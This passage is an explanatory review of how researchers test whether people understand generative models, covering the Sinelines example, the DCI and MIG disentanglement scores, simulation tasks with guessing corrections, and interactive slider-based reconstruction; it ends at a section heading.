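# Human-subject tests of generative-model interpretability: simulation tasks and task-integrated visualisation

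## What does it mean for a person to understand a generative model?

Interpretability research studies whether people can understand what a machine-learning model does. Much of it concerns models that sort or predict things, such as a program that labels an X-ray as healthy or diseased. A smaller part concerns generative models, which produce new data such as pictures of faces, curves or passages of text. To test whether people understand a generative model, researchers show participants how it behaves, set them a task and score the result.

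In its simplest form a generative model is a function, x = g(z). It takes a short list of numbers z, the representation, and returns an instance x, which is usually much larger than the list. Each number in the list is a latent dimension, "latent" because only its effects appear in the finished picture or curve. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, made a dataset called Sinelines for which the whole function fits on one line:

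xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

Each instance is a curve of 64 points, and t marks the position along it. The first two numbers describe a straight line with slope z₁ and intercept z₂ (its height at t = 0). The other three add a wave with amplitude z₃, frequency z₄ and phase z₅ (where in its cycle the wave starts). Ross and colleagues sampled the slope uniformly from −1 to 1, the intercept from a standard normal distribution, the amplitude and frequency from exponential distributions with mean 1, and the phase uniformly from 0 to 2π.

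When z = (0.5, 1, 2, 1, 0), the curve is 0.5t + 1 + 2 sin t. The table gives a few of its values and shows what happens when one number in z changes.

| Setting | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting curve | 1.00 | 3.18 | 3.82 | 2.78 |
| Intercept z₂ raised from 1 to 2 | 2.00 | 4.18 | 4.82 | 3.78 |
| Slope z₁ lowered from 0.5 to −0.5 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 1.82 | −0.22 |
| Mixed dimension u₁ (see below) raised by 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.68 | 4.57 | 3.78 |

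Someone who understands z₂ can predict that raising it will lift the whole curve without changing its shape, and someone who understands z₁ can predict which way changing it will tilt the curve. This understanding has to hold for every curve the model can draw, including ones the person has never seen. It also has to cover how the dimensions depend on one another. Even in this simple formula, frequency and phase have no effect when the amplitude is zero, and a phase of 0 gives the same curve as a phase of 2π.

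### The same curves with mixed dimensions

We can replace slope and intercept with two new numbers, u₁ and u₂, where the slope is u₁ + u₂ and the intercept is u₁ − u₂. The starting curve has u₁ = 0.75 and u₂ = −0.25. The new model can draw exactly the same curves as the old one, but raising u₁ both lifts and tilts the curve, as the last row of the table shows. Neither dimension controls height alone, so to lift the curve by 1 without tilting it, a user has to raise u₁ by 0.5 and lower u₂ by 0.5.

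Researchers call the original version disentangled, because each latent dimension controls one recognisable property, and the mixed version entangled. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) gives the example of an entangled dimension that might change both hairstyle and skin tone in pictures of faces. A patient user could still work out the rule for u₁ and u₂, since it involves only two dimensions and simple addition. But a trained neural network can mix all its dimensions at once, in ways more complicated than addition.

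Ross and colleagues know the formula for Sinelines because they wrote it. Nobody has such a formula for faces or handwriting, so a network has to learn a representation from examples. An autoencoder does this with two networks: an encoder that compresses an instance x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder, which is the generative model, that rebuilds x from z. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt instance is close to the original, but it does not favour dimensions of z that a person could name.

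A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that returns a probability distribution over z instead of a single value. Training penalises this distribution for differing from a fixed reference, usually a normal distribution with independent dimensions. Because of this penalty, VAEs have a reputation for tidier representations than plain autoencoders. The β-VAE, a later variant, strengthens the penalty by multiplying it. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the β-TCVAE, which specifically penalises statistical dependence between latent dimensions.

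None of these methods can guarantee a disentangled result. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning a disentangled representation from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. The two versions of Sinelines help illustrate why. They draw the same curves, so we cannot tell from the curves alone which set of dimensions is right.

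### Scoring disentanglement without people

Machine-learning researchers mostly judge representations with automatic scores. Two of these scores matter for the user studies. Both compare the latent dimensions with the true factors, which are the properties used to generate the data.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a regressor, a simple predictive model, to predict each true factor from the latent dimensions, and record how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. For latent dimension i, let Pᵢ be its contributions to the K factors, scaled so that they add up to 1. Its disentanglement score is

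Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the contributions spread out, with logarithms to base K. A dimension that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a dimension that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall figure is an average that gives more weight to dimensions that contribute more. Completeness reverses the comparison and checks whether each factor depends on one dimension or on several, while informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. When Ross and colleagues quote a DCI score, they mean the disentanglement part.

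The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed, needs no regressor. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in the definition that *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives. For each true factor v, the score takes the latent dimension with the most information about v, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the entropy of v:

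MIG = average over factors of [I(best; v) − I(second best; v)] / H(v)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value to catch cases like u₁ and u₂, where two dimensions each carry some of the information about the same factor.

On the mixed version of Sinelines, the DCI score is about 0.83 and MIG is 0.6. Since u₁ and u₂ matter equally for slope and intercept, each gets a DCI score of 1 − log₅ 2, or about 0.57, while the other three dimensions get 1. MIG is lower because the gap is zero for two of the five factors. Neither figure measures how hard a person would find the mixture. A low score also does not mean that information is missing. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation that spreads every factor evenly over every dimension and has a disentanglement score of 0, even though a linear predictor recovers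 the factors perfectly.

The scores for trained models were roughly as expected. On Sinelines, Ross and colleagues found a DCI score of 0.21 and a MIG of 0.03 for an autoencoder, 0.40 and 0.15 for a VAE, and 1.00 on both for the true formula. The VAE had partly separated the line from the wave. Results were similar on dSprites, a set of small black-and-white images whose makers set the shape, size, rotation and position of each figure. The autoencoder scored 0.14 on DCI and 0.03 on MIG, and the VAE scored 0.40 and 0.09.

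### When nobody knows the true factors

Computing either score requires knowing the true factors behind the data, which in practice usually means using synthetic data. Ross and colleagues could not compute either one on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because its labels identify the digit but not the other factors that make one handwritten 4 differ from another.

The simplest substitute is visual inspection. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), which studies a robot arm that works from camera images, shows pictures of what each latent dimension changes, because it has no score that works without the true factors. In one row, the cube is either on the table or in the gripper, with nothing in between.

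Other researchers try to supply the missing labels. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, to propose factors for a set of videos and then label the videos. On 100 samples of talking faces, its accuracy against human annotation was 100% for sex, 84% for hair colour and 63% for shirt colour. They also ranked several disentanglement methods using the automatic labels, and the ranking was almost the same as with the true labels. However, the ranking test used two simple synthetic datasets, so it provides weaker evidence for complex, real videos, where automatic labels are most needed.

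Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, evaluate disentanglement without labels. One of their methods changes one latent dimension at a time, records how much each feature of the output varies, and uses an index to summarise how separate the dimensions' effects are. They call the index a non-causal surrogate. It agreed well with the older scores where they could compute both, but it measures only separation. Two dimensions can affect quite different parts of an image without either meaning anything to a viewer.

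### Why a high score is not understanding

Sometimes an entangled model gets a high disentanglement score. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial encoders with known properties and ran the standard scores on them. An encoder that mixed the factors together scored about 0.42 on DCI when it had one and a half times as many dimensions as factors, and about 0.80 when it had ten times as many, although it was equally entangled in both cases. This problem does not affect the Sinelines and dSprites figures, because Ross and colleagues gave those models five dimensions for five factors. MIG has a different weakness. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that it can be high when a single dimension carries all the factors, because each factor then has a clear most informative dimension and the formula does not check whether that dimension is the same for every factor.

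Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, found the problem with an older score, which is based on how well a classifier can guess which factor the experimenter held fixed. Their models scored almost perfectly, but when they looked at how each of the five dimensions changed the images, generally only two seemed well learnt, and even those might have been entangled. They inspected the images themselves rather than testing participants, but the disagreement is still a reason for caution about treating such a score as evidence of what people understand.

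Even if the score is right, it describes a relation between two lists of numbers. Eastwood and colleagues showed that when there are as many dimensions as factors and contribution is measured suitably, perfect scores on all three parts of DCI determine each factor only up to an invertible transformation. A slope dimension could therefore have almost no effect over nine tenths of its range, change the output almost entirely in the last tenth, and still score perfectly. The true Sinelines formula also scores 1.00, including on its frequency dimension, which has no visible effect when the wave is flat.

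When Ross and colleagues wrote, they knew of no work that had compared disentanglement scores with human understanding. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) later found that more disentangled representations were more interpretable in recommender systems. But it measured interpretability with feature attribution, a calculation of which inputs drive an output, so it found a link between two computed quantities.

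### Showing a dimension to a person

Before people can be tested on a latent dimension, they have to see what it does. Researchers usually show them in one of three ways. A latent traversal is a row of instances in which one dimension takes evenly spaced values while the others stay fixed. For z₁, it would be a row of curves, each steeper than the last. Exemplars are separate instances grouped by the value of the dimension, such as eight curves with low slopes beside eight with high slopes, all with different waves. A slider lets the user change the dimension and watch the instance change with it.

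The choice between traversals, exemplars and sliders affects what a person can learn. If a traversal of frequency starts from a nearly flat wave, the curves look almost identical, and a reasonable viewer would conclude that the dimension does nothing. Exemplars vary in every other respect too, so the viewer has to find what they have in common. Sliders let the user try combinations from any starting point, but the user has to do the exploring, and the work grows with the number of sliders. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentGandr* that the face generator StyleGAN2 can have 512 latent dimensions or more, too many for one slider each. Interfaces for such models usually offer a handful of sliders for the directions in which the representation varies most.

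People find even a handful of dimensions hard to work with. Dang and colleagues had 138 people steer StyleGAN2 with between one and ten sliders. Each person used both plain sliders and sliders with a strip of preview images, in effect a small latent traversal. More sliders made the task harder. The previews made people's moves more goal-directed, but there was no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate, and people could not always understand what an individual dimension did even with the previews.

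### From a score to understanding

Researchers can't observe understanding directly. They can ask participants whether they understood a model, but people often overrate their grasp of how things work. In an earlier study of a different kind of model, Todd Kulesza and colleagues questioned participants and subtracted the number of false statements in their answers from the number of true ones, which meant transcribing every interview and sorting the statements by hand. Most researchers set a task instead. In a simulation-proxy task, participants use a visualisation to predict something about the model. In interactive reconstruction, they adjust the latent dimensions until the output matches a target.

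Ross and colleagues collected their evidence in two ways that are common in this field. They ran think-aloud studies, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work, with three people on the synthetic datasets and ten on MNIST, all students recruited through computer science mailing lists. They also ran larger studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay, and analysed results from 90 workers on the synthetic data and 105 on MNIST. The students' remarks can reveal why someone moved a slider, but thirteen people used to computing are a narrow sample. The crowd workers are more numerous and more varied, but their data are mainly a log of answers, movements and times, plus a few ratings. Because they are paid a flat fee, they also earn more per hour by finishing quickly.

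Inferring understanding from a participant's score assumes that the participant could not have scored as well without understanding the model. But someone who guesses luckily, or moves sliders until the curves match, can get as many correct answers as someone who knows what the latent variable z₂ does.

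## How does a simulation-proxy task work?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels. At the application-grounded level, real users do the real job. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help while researchers check whether their diagnoses improve. At the human-grounded level, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, and they often need no special training. At the functionally grounded level, researchers use a formal measure as a proxy for interpretability, without human participants.

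Disentanglement scores such as DCI and MIG are functionally grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such measures mainly for types of model already validated in experiments with people, and disentangled representations had not been validated this way when researchers began to rank them by score. Simulation-proxy tasks are human-grounded. They cost less than a study with doctors, and researchers can run them before anyone has decided what the model is for. But researchers have to assume that people who do well on the simplified task would also do well on the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that designing simplified tasks that justify this assumption is an open problem.

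### Predicting what a model will do

In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation of a model, and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model returns, even when the model is wrong. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions a classifier that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a question showed this classifier's rules and the record of a patient with asthma, the right answer would be a reduced risk, and a doctor who relied on medical knowledge would get it wrong.

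In counterfactual simulation, participants see the explanation, the input and the output, and work out what would have to change for the model to return a different output. If a classifier rates a patient as high-risk, for example, a participant might answer that adding asthma to the record would change the rating. In a common variant, the experimenter specifies the change and asks whether the output would be different.

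Both kinds of question are easiest to set when a person can follow all the model's calculations in a reasonable time. Lage and colleagues point out that this is possible with five if-then rules but much harder with 5,000.

### Testing rules on a crowd

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make rules hard to follow. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is a longer account of the same experiments and gives the full design. The models were decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The researchers wrote the sets by hand to resemble those that learning programs produce.

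Participants used the rules to recommend meals to aliens, or medicines in a version meant to feel riskier. For example, a rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens like, and every question was about a different alien, so participants had to rely on the rules. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as dairy, grains and so on.

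Each participant answered three types of question in rotation:

- **Simulation:** given three observations about an alien, choose a meal or medicine that would satisfy it.
- **Verification:** given the observations and a recommendation, decide whether the alien would be satisfied.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the alien's satisfaction would change if one observation were replaced by another.

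The researchers took several steps to stop people scoring well without reading the rules. Verification and counterfactual questions had equal numbers of each answer, so a participant who always gave the same answer would get only half right. Every question required all three observations. Participants' data counted only if they got three practice questions right, one of each type. Those who made a mistake got one more set of three.

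This practice test removed most of the sample. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, but analysed data from only 367. They paid workers $3 for a session averaging about 19 minutes. Some of the excluded workers were probably rushing to get paid, but the researchers also think the tasks were hard for people without training. The results therefore describe people who could already handle logical rules.

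New concepts slowed these people down most. Each one, a combination of observations that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds to the time needed for a correct answer. Each additional line of rules added about one second, and repeating the same observation in more rules had no clear effect. The researchers were surprised that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each combination in full than when they used a name defined separately.

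None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits, where people entered an answer as time ran out rather than leave a question blank.

Counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and produced more errors, but the kinds of complexity ranked in the same order for every question type. Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies could save money by using simulation questions alone. That is reasonable for choosing among these three question types, since all of them involve working through the same rules. The consistent ranking is weaker evidence about real work such as finding a model's mistakes, which they leave to future studies.

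### Spotting the intruder

Forward simulation is awkward for generative models because their outputs are large. A participant can tick a label such as "dairy", but can't easily write down the picture or document a model will produce. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues avoided this by asking people to spot something the model had not produced.

"Reading Tea Leaves" studied topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the proportions of the topics in a document play much the same role as the representation z. In the word intrusion test, a participant sees the five most probable words from one topic and a sixth word, the intruder, which is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people can quickly find the intruder in *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*.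 They can only guess at the intruder in *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, which suggests that the topic has no recognisable theme. The score for a topic is the fraction of participants who find the intruder, and guessing would give one in six.

A second test, topic intrusion, checks the topics that the model assigns to whole documents. Participants read a document's title and first few sentences, then see four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics according to the model, and participants have to find the fourth, which has a low probability. Participants' answers matched the models' topic assignments well for the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

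Chang and colleagues trained three types of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, and had eight Mechanical Turk workers do each task. The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but its topics did worst in the human tests. In one topic from another model, seven of the eight workers chose *taxis* as the odd one out among words such as *legislation* and *committee*, although it was one of the topic's most probable words. Automatic measures of fit had missed such incoherent topics because they depend only on the probability of the text.

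Doshi-Velez and Kim classify the intrusion test as a form of forward simulation because the participant has to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. But the participant sees no explanation and doesn't need to learn anything about the model. People reject *apple* from a list of animals because they already know it isn't one. The test therefore measures how well a model's topics match concepts people already have, which is narrower than whether people can predict what the model will do.

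### One hidden dimension at a time

Ross and colleagues' single-dimension task applies simulation to models of the form x = g(z). The participant sees the output x and works out one of the numbers in z, which reverses the usual direction of simulation.

To make a question, a program takes a representation z from held-out data. It chooses one dimension zᵢ, picks a band (low, medium or high) at random, and replaces zᵢ with a value from that band, leaving the other dimensions unchanged. The participant sees the resulting curve or image and has to say whether the hidden "dial", as the interface calls a dimension, is low, medium or high.

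The low band runs from the 1st to the 5th percentile of the values that the dimension takes in the held-out data. The medium band runs from the 48th to the 52nd percentile and the high band from the 95th to the 99th. For the true Sinelines formula, we can calculate the approximate bands from the distributions that generated the data:

| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope z₁ | −0.98 to −0.90 | −0.04 to 0.04 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
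| Intercept z₂ | −2.33 to −1.64 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 1.64 to 2.33 |
| Amplitude z₃ and frequency z₄ | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.73 | 3.00 to 4.61 |
| Phase z₅ | 0.06 to 0.31 | 3.02 to 3.27 | 5.97 to 6.22 |

The bands are far enough apart that participants never have to judge a borderline slope or intercept. Phase is harder to judge because it is circular, so its low and high bands produce nearly identical curves.

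A visualisation elsewhere on the screen shows what the dimension does. Ross and colleagues tested two versions. One used latent traversals in five rows, each starting from a different random z, with the dimension set to seven evenly spaced values from low to high. The other used exemplars, with eight instances in each of three groups labelled low, medium and high. In either version, the examples might be misleading by chance, so participants could press a button to see more.

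Suppose the question is about slope and the curve climbs steeply with a slight ripple. The participant sees that the exemplar curves in the high group all climb while those in the low group fall, and answers "high". The interface then shows the correct answer. Participants answered two questions about each dimension, or ten for each five-dimensional model. They also rated how confident they were and whether the dial made sense to them.

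Ross and colleagues built this task as a comparison for interactive reconstruction, and deliberately gave it features they considered weak. It covers one dimension at a time, keeps the visualisation separate from the question, and gives feedback only after the participant answers. They argue that many existing simulation tasks also separate the visualisation from the question and give little feedback. Even so, the task's failure to clearly distinguish interpretable models from uninterpretable ones doesn't show that every possible simulation task would fail.

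### Correcting for guesses

Someone who knows nothing about a dial will still be right a third of the time on average. Examiners have long had the same problem with multiple-choice tests, and Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains the traditional correction. It assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. If a participant knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected fraction correct, p, with three options is

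p = k + (1 − k)/3

Solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3)

A participant who gets 75% right therefore "knows" (0.75 − 0.333)/0.667, or 62.5%, of the answers. Frary writes the correction using counts, as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number right, W the number wrong and C the number of options. On 100 questions this gives the same result, 75 − 25/2 = 62.5.

The correction removes only the average benefit of guessing. On ten questions, about one in 13 people who guess every answer will get six or more right, and the formula estimates that a person with six right knew 40% of the answers. The correction is therefore more useful for estimating the average of a large group than for assessing one person.

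Frary calls the assumption behind the formula simplistic, because people often know enough to rule out some options. On 15 questions with four options each, someone who can rule out one option per question and guesses among the rest should get five right and ten wrong. Their corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7, although they didn't know any of the answers. The effect is larger with three options. Ruling out one raises the expected score to 50%, which the formula corrects to 25%.

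Phase can produce the opposite error. A participant who understands phase perfectly can recognise the medium band but will struggle to tell low from high. If they answer every medium question and half of the others correctly, they score two thirds, and the formula estimates their knowledge at only 50%.

### When people match pictures by eye

Looking for resemblances is a bigger problem for the correction than partial knowledge is. One student in Ross and colleagues' think-aloud study described the strategy as matching "directly", without trying to tell the dimensions apart. In the exemplar version, this means choosing whichever of the three groups looks most like the curve in the question.

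Participants can succeed by matching even when a dimension is entangled. In the mixed version of Sinelines, raising u₁ both lifts and tilts the curve. The curves in the high group for u₁ therefore tend to sit high and climb, and a new curve with a high u₁ will often look like them. A participant can correctly answer "high" without noticing that u₁ has two effects, but would still be unable to use u₁ to lift a curve without tilting it.

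These participants do look at the visualisation, but they use it as an answer key. They aren't guessing at random either, so subtracting a third of the unknown answers is not enough. If matching succeeds with probability m whenever the participant doesn't know the answer, the equation becomes

p = k + (1 − k)m

and the solution is k = (p − m)/(1 − m). For a participant who scores 75%, the known fraction is 62.5% if m is one third, 37.5% if m is 0.6, and zero if m is 0.75. The score can't tell us which of these is right, and m probably varies between models, because some produce groups that are easier to tell apart by eye. Estimating m would take a control condition.

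Recognising what "high" looks like is arguably a form of understanding, and it is enough for someone who only has to sort images with the examples in view. Someone who wants to predict what happens when two dimensions change together needs more than this, because each question in the single-dimension task covers only one dimension.

### Why researchers use these tasks

Despite these problems, simulation tasks have practical advantages. Researchers can use them with any model that has inputs and outputs, whatever its internal structure. A program can score the answers immediately, with no interviews to transcribe. A single-dimension question also needs only stored pictures, so the model doesn't have to run in the participant's browser.

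The single-dimension task can also be used with embeddings, which turn an instance into a list of numbers but can't turn the numbers back into an instance. Interactive reconstruction doesn't work for embeddings because moving a slider wouldn't produce an instance to look at. For the single-dimension task, the researcher can find or construct instances that have a low or high value on the dimension.

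Because the scoring is automatic, a program can use people's responses to search for an interpretable model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did this with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the input. One dataset concerned whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous, and another whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset, the researchers trained 500 trees that were accurate enough to use. They showed participants a tree and an example, asked them to predict the tree's answer, and treated a shorter average response time as a sign of a more interpretable tree.

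Testing all 500 trees on people would have taken too long. Instead, the program estimated the response time for each untested tree from the results for similar trees, and chose the next one to test by finding the lowest value of

μ − κσ

Here μ is the estimated response time, σ is its uncertainty, and κ, which they set to 1, controls how much the uncertainty counts. The rule favours trees that are probably quick to follow, but it can also select trees whose response times are still very uncertain.

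Average response times fell over ten rounds. The search found a tree with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and one that used few features on the income data. This suggests that no single automatic measure of simplicity would have worked for both datasets. However, only nine people took part in the mushroom experiment and seven in the income experiment, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. Practice may explain a little of the improvement, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became about two seconds faster.

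Larger samples would make such a search expensive. The appendix to *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes a Mechanical Turk pilot in which responses averaged 31.6 seconds for a tree with medium-length paths (33 responses) and 30.9 seconds for one with long paths (24 responses), too close to tell apart. A full search with samples of that size would have cost around $1,000. Lage and colleagues used machine-learning researchers instead of Mechanical Turk workers because the same people could return for every round and their times varied less.

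## How does interactive reconstruction build the visualisation into the answer?

In interactive reconstruction, the participant sees a target curve or image beside the model's current output and moves sliders until the two match. Moving the sliders shows how the model behaves and is also the only way to answer. In the single-dimension task, by contrast, a participant can pick one of three answers after only glancing at the examples or ignoring them.

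Ross and colleagues define the task for any generative model g. The researcher has to supply a distribution p(Z) from which to draw representations, a permitted range for each latent dimension, a distance d between two instances, a threshold ε and a time T. Each question then has four steps:

1. The program draws two representations, z and z′, independently from p(Z).
2. It displays the starting instance x = g(z), the target x′ = g(z′) and the distance d(x, x′) between them.
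3. The participant changes the numbers in z. After each change, the program redraws x and updates the distance.
4. The question ends when d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A participant who has tried for T seconds without success may skip it.

Participants can always reach the target because the same model generated it, so setting every slider to its value in z′ would bring the distance to zero. For most models, Ross and colleagues drew z and z′ from held-out data and ran each slider from the lowest to the highest value in those data, which kept z′ within range. If the target were a real handwritten digit, a participant could understand an autoencoder perfectly and still fail to match it, because autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar images only approximately.

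Only the distance between the curves counts, so participants don't have to find z′ itself. If the target curve has a phase of 0, a phase of 2π works just as well.

### A Sinelines question with numbers

For Sinelines, the distance is the fraction of the 64 points at which the two curves differ by more than 0.5:

d(x, x′) = (number of points where |xₜ − x′ₜ| > 0.5) / 64

The screen shows 1 − d as percentage agreement. Ross and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so participants need 90% agreement, which requires at least 58 matching points.

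Suppose that t runs from 0 to 6.3 in steps of 0.1 and that the target is 0.5t + 1 + 2 sin t. The starting curve has the same wave, but its slope is −0.5 and its intercept is 2. The curves differ by |1 − t|, which is at most 0.5 from t = 0.5 to t = 1.5. Eleven of the 64 points therefore match, and the participant starts at 17%. The table shows what happens when they raise the slope and then lower the intercept.

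| Slope | Intercept | Matching points | Agreement | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 11 | 17% | 8.04 |
| 0.26 | 2 | 42 | 66% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 64 | 100% | 0.16 |

Agreement is lowest when the slope is exactly right, because the curves are then parallel and one unit apart, so no point is within 0.5. A participant who understands the intercept will see this and lower one of the curves, and agreement will jump from 0% to 100% when the gap shrinks to 0.5. Someone who watches only the percentage will probably stop at a slope of about 0.26.

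For Sinelines, the interface overlaid the two curves by default and drew dotted lines around the region that counted as a match, so participants could use these visual cues as well as the percentage. They could skip after 30 seconds, or 45 seconds on MNIST. The hidden countdown paused whenever they were inactive for more than three seconds. Ross and colleagues set these limits at roughly double the median time in small pilots.

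Once participants reach the limit, they can skip the question or keep working on it. The average time per Sinelines question ranged from 53 to 99 seconds, depending on the model. Questions go unsolved when participants choose to move on, so the results depend partly on patience.

### What the log of movements can show

While a slider is moving, the program saves z and x every tenth of a second. It also records each change of slider or direction, so researchers can replay nearly everything a participant did. Ross and colleagues calculate four measures from these data and add one rating.

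Completion rate is the fraction of questions a participant solves. It is the measure most like an ordinary test score, but a participant who reaches 89% on a question gets no credit for it. Response time is the average time spent on a question. A short time can mean the participant knew what to do, or that they skipped the question as soon as they could.

Slide distance is the total movement of the sliders, measured in full slider widths, with each change to a discrete setting counting as 1. Raising the slope from −0.5 to 0.5 uses about half a width. A participant who sweeps the slider from end to end twice before settling on 0.5 uses more than two widths. The measure could therefore distinguish someone who knows where to set the sliders from someone who experiments, even if both solve the question. But it also depends on how far apart z and z′ are, because it includes the movement that even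 an expert would need.

The area under the error curve, or error AUC, combines the size of the error with how long it lasts. The program plots the mean squared difference between x and x′ against time and takes the area underneath. If a participant studies the starting curves for five seconds, corrects the slope, pauses for five seconds and then corrects the intercept, the area is about 8 × 5 + 1 × 5, or 45. If the participant waits 20 seconds before making the same moves, the area is about 165. Large early improvements reduce error AUC, even on questions that the participant never solves. The measure depends on the scale of the data, so values for curves and images are not comparable.

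After finishing the questions about a model, participants also rate the questions' difficulty from 1 to 7. The rating can detect strain that the other measures miss, for example when someone solves every question but finds the model exhausting to use.

### Showing the whole model

Ross and colleagues give four reasons for the design: it shows the whole model, shows the dimensions jointly, keeps the display and the question together, and gives continuous feedback. They built the single-dimension task to lack all four features, so comparing the two tasks can't show which feature matters. The case for each feature rests on research from other fields.

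The idea of showing the whole model comes from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). The paper calls an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete if it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). Replacing a complicated calculation with a simpler one makes an explanation less sound, while describing only part of the calculation makes it less complete.

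Kulesza and colleagues tested soundness and completeness by giving 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper sheets explaining how a program had picked the songs. Four groups received sheets that differed in the two properties. Each person's score was the number of true statements they made minus the number of false ones. People whose sheets were highly sound and highly complete got three of the four best scores, although the researchers had expected so much information to overload them. People with sound but incomplete sheets scored among the worst. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people.

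Interactive reconstruction is sound, because every picture on the screen is a real output of the model. It is complete in a different way from the paper sheets, because participants can reach every output within the slider ranges but see only one at a time. Five sliders with only seven positions each would give 16,807 combinations, and nobody will try more than a small fraction of them. The study of song recommendations supports giving people complete information, but it does not show whether being able to reach all of it works as well as having it written down.

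Revealing information gradually may have an advantage, though. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares detailed explanations shown all at once with ones that users could open step by step. Users who opened the details gradually took in more than those who got only a summary, and reported a similar mental load. Showing all the details at once overloaded people and did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries did. Sliders also let people choose what to look at next, but people have no list of what there is to find.

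### Moving several dimensions together

The argument for showing dimensions jointly comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few items in working memory. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, distinguishes material that people can learn piece by piece from material whose parts interact. A learner can memorise most foreign nouns without knowing the others, but has to consider both axes at once to move an object diagonally on a grid.

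The mixed version of Sinelines resembles the grid because lifting a curve without tilting it requires changing both u₁ and u₂. A latent traversal of either dimension alone won't show this. In the original version, a participant with all five sliders can raise the amplitude of a flat wave before adjusting the frequency.

Sweller treats the cognitive load from interacting dimensions as fixed for a given learner, and says that better presentation can remove only the load that the presentation adds. Interacting dimensions can therefore still be hard to understand in a joint display. A joint display also adds little when the dimensions are independent. Slope and intercept, for example, are almost as clear in two separate traversals as they are with two sliders. The argument for a joint display therefore applies most strongly to entangled models, which people will find hard in any format.

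Other parts of the theory count against the design. Ross and colleagues expect people to learn what the dimensions mean by doing the task. But Sweller argues that beginners who work step by step to close the gap to a goal can reach it efficiently while learning little, because comparing each state with the goal uses up their working memory. He cites experiments in which students learned more from problems without a specific goal, such as finding as many angles as possible in a geometry diagram. Interactive reconstruction always sets a specific goal, so a few minutes of free exploration before the scored questions might teach people more.

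Sweller and Chandler (1994), in *Why Some Material Is Difficult to Learn*, report four experiments on learning to use equipment such as computer applications. When the material had many interacting parts, people learned better without the equipment in front of them. None of the experiments used a generative model, and a manual for an autoencoder's dimensions would be hard to write. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people learn best through hands-on practice.

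### Keeping the display and the question together

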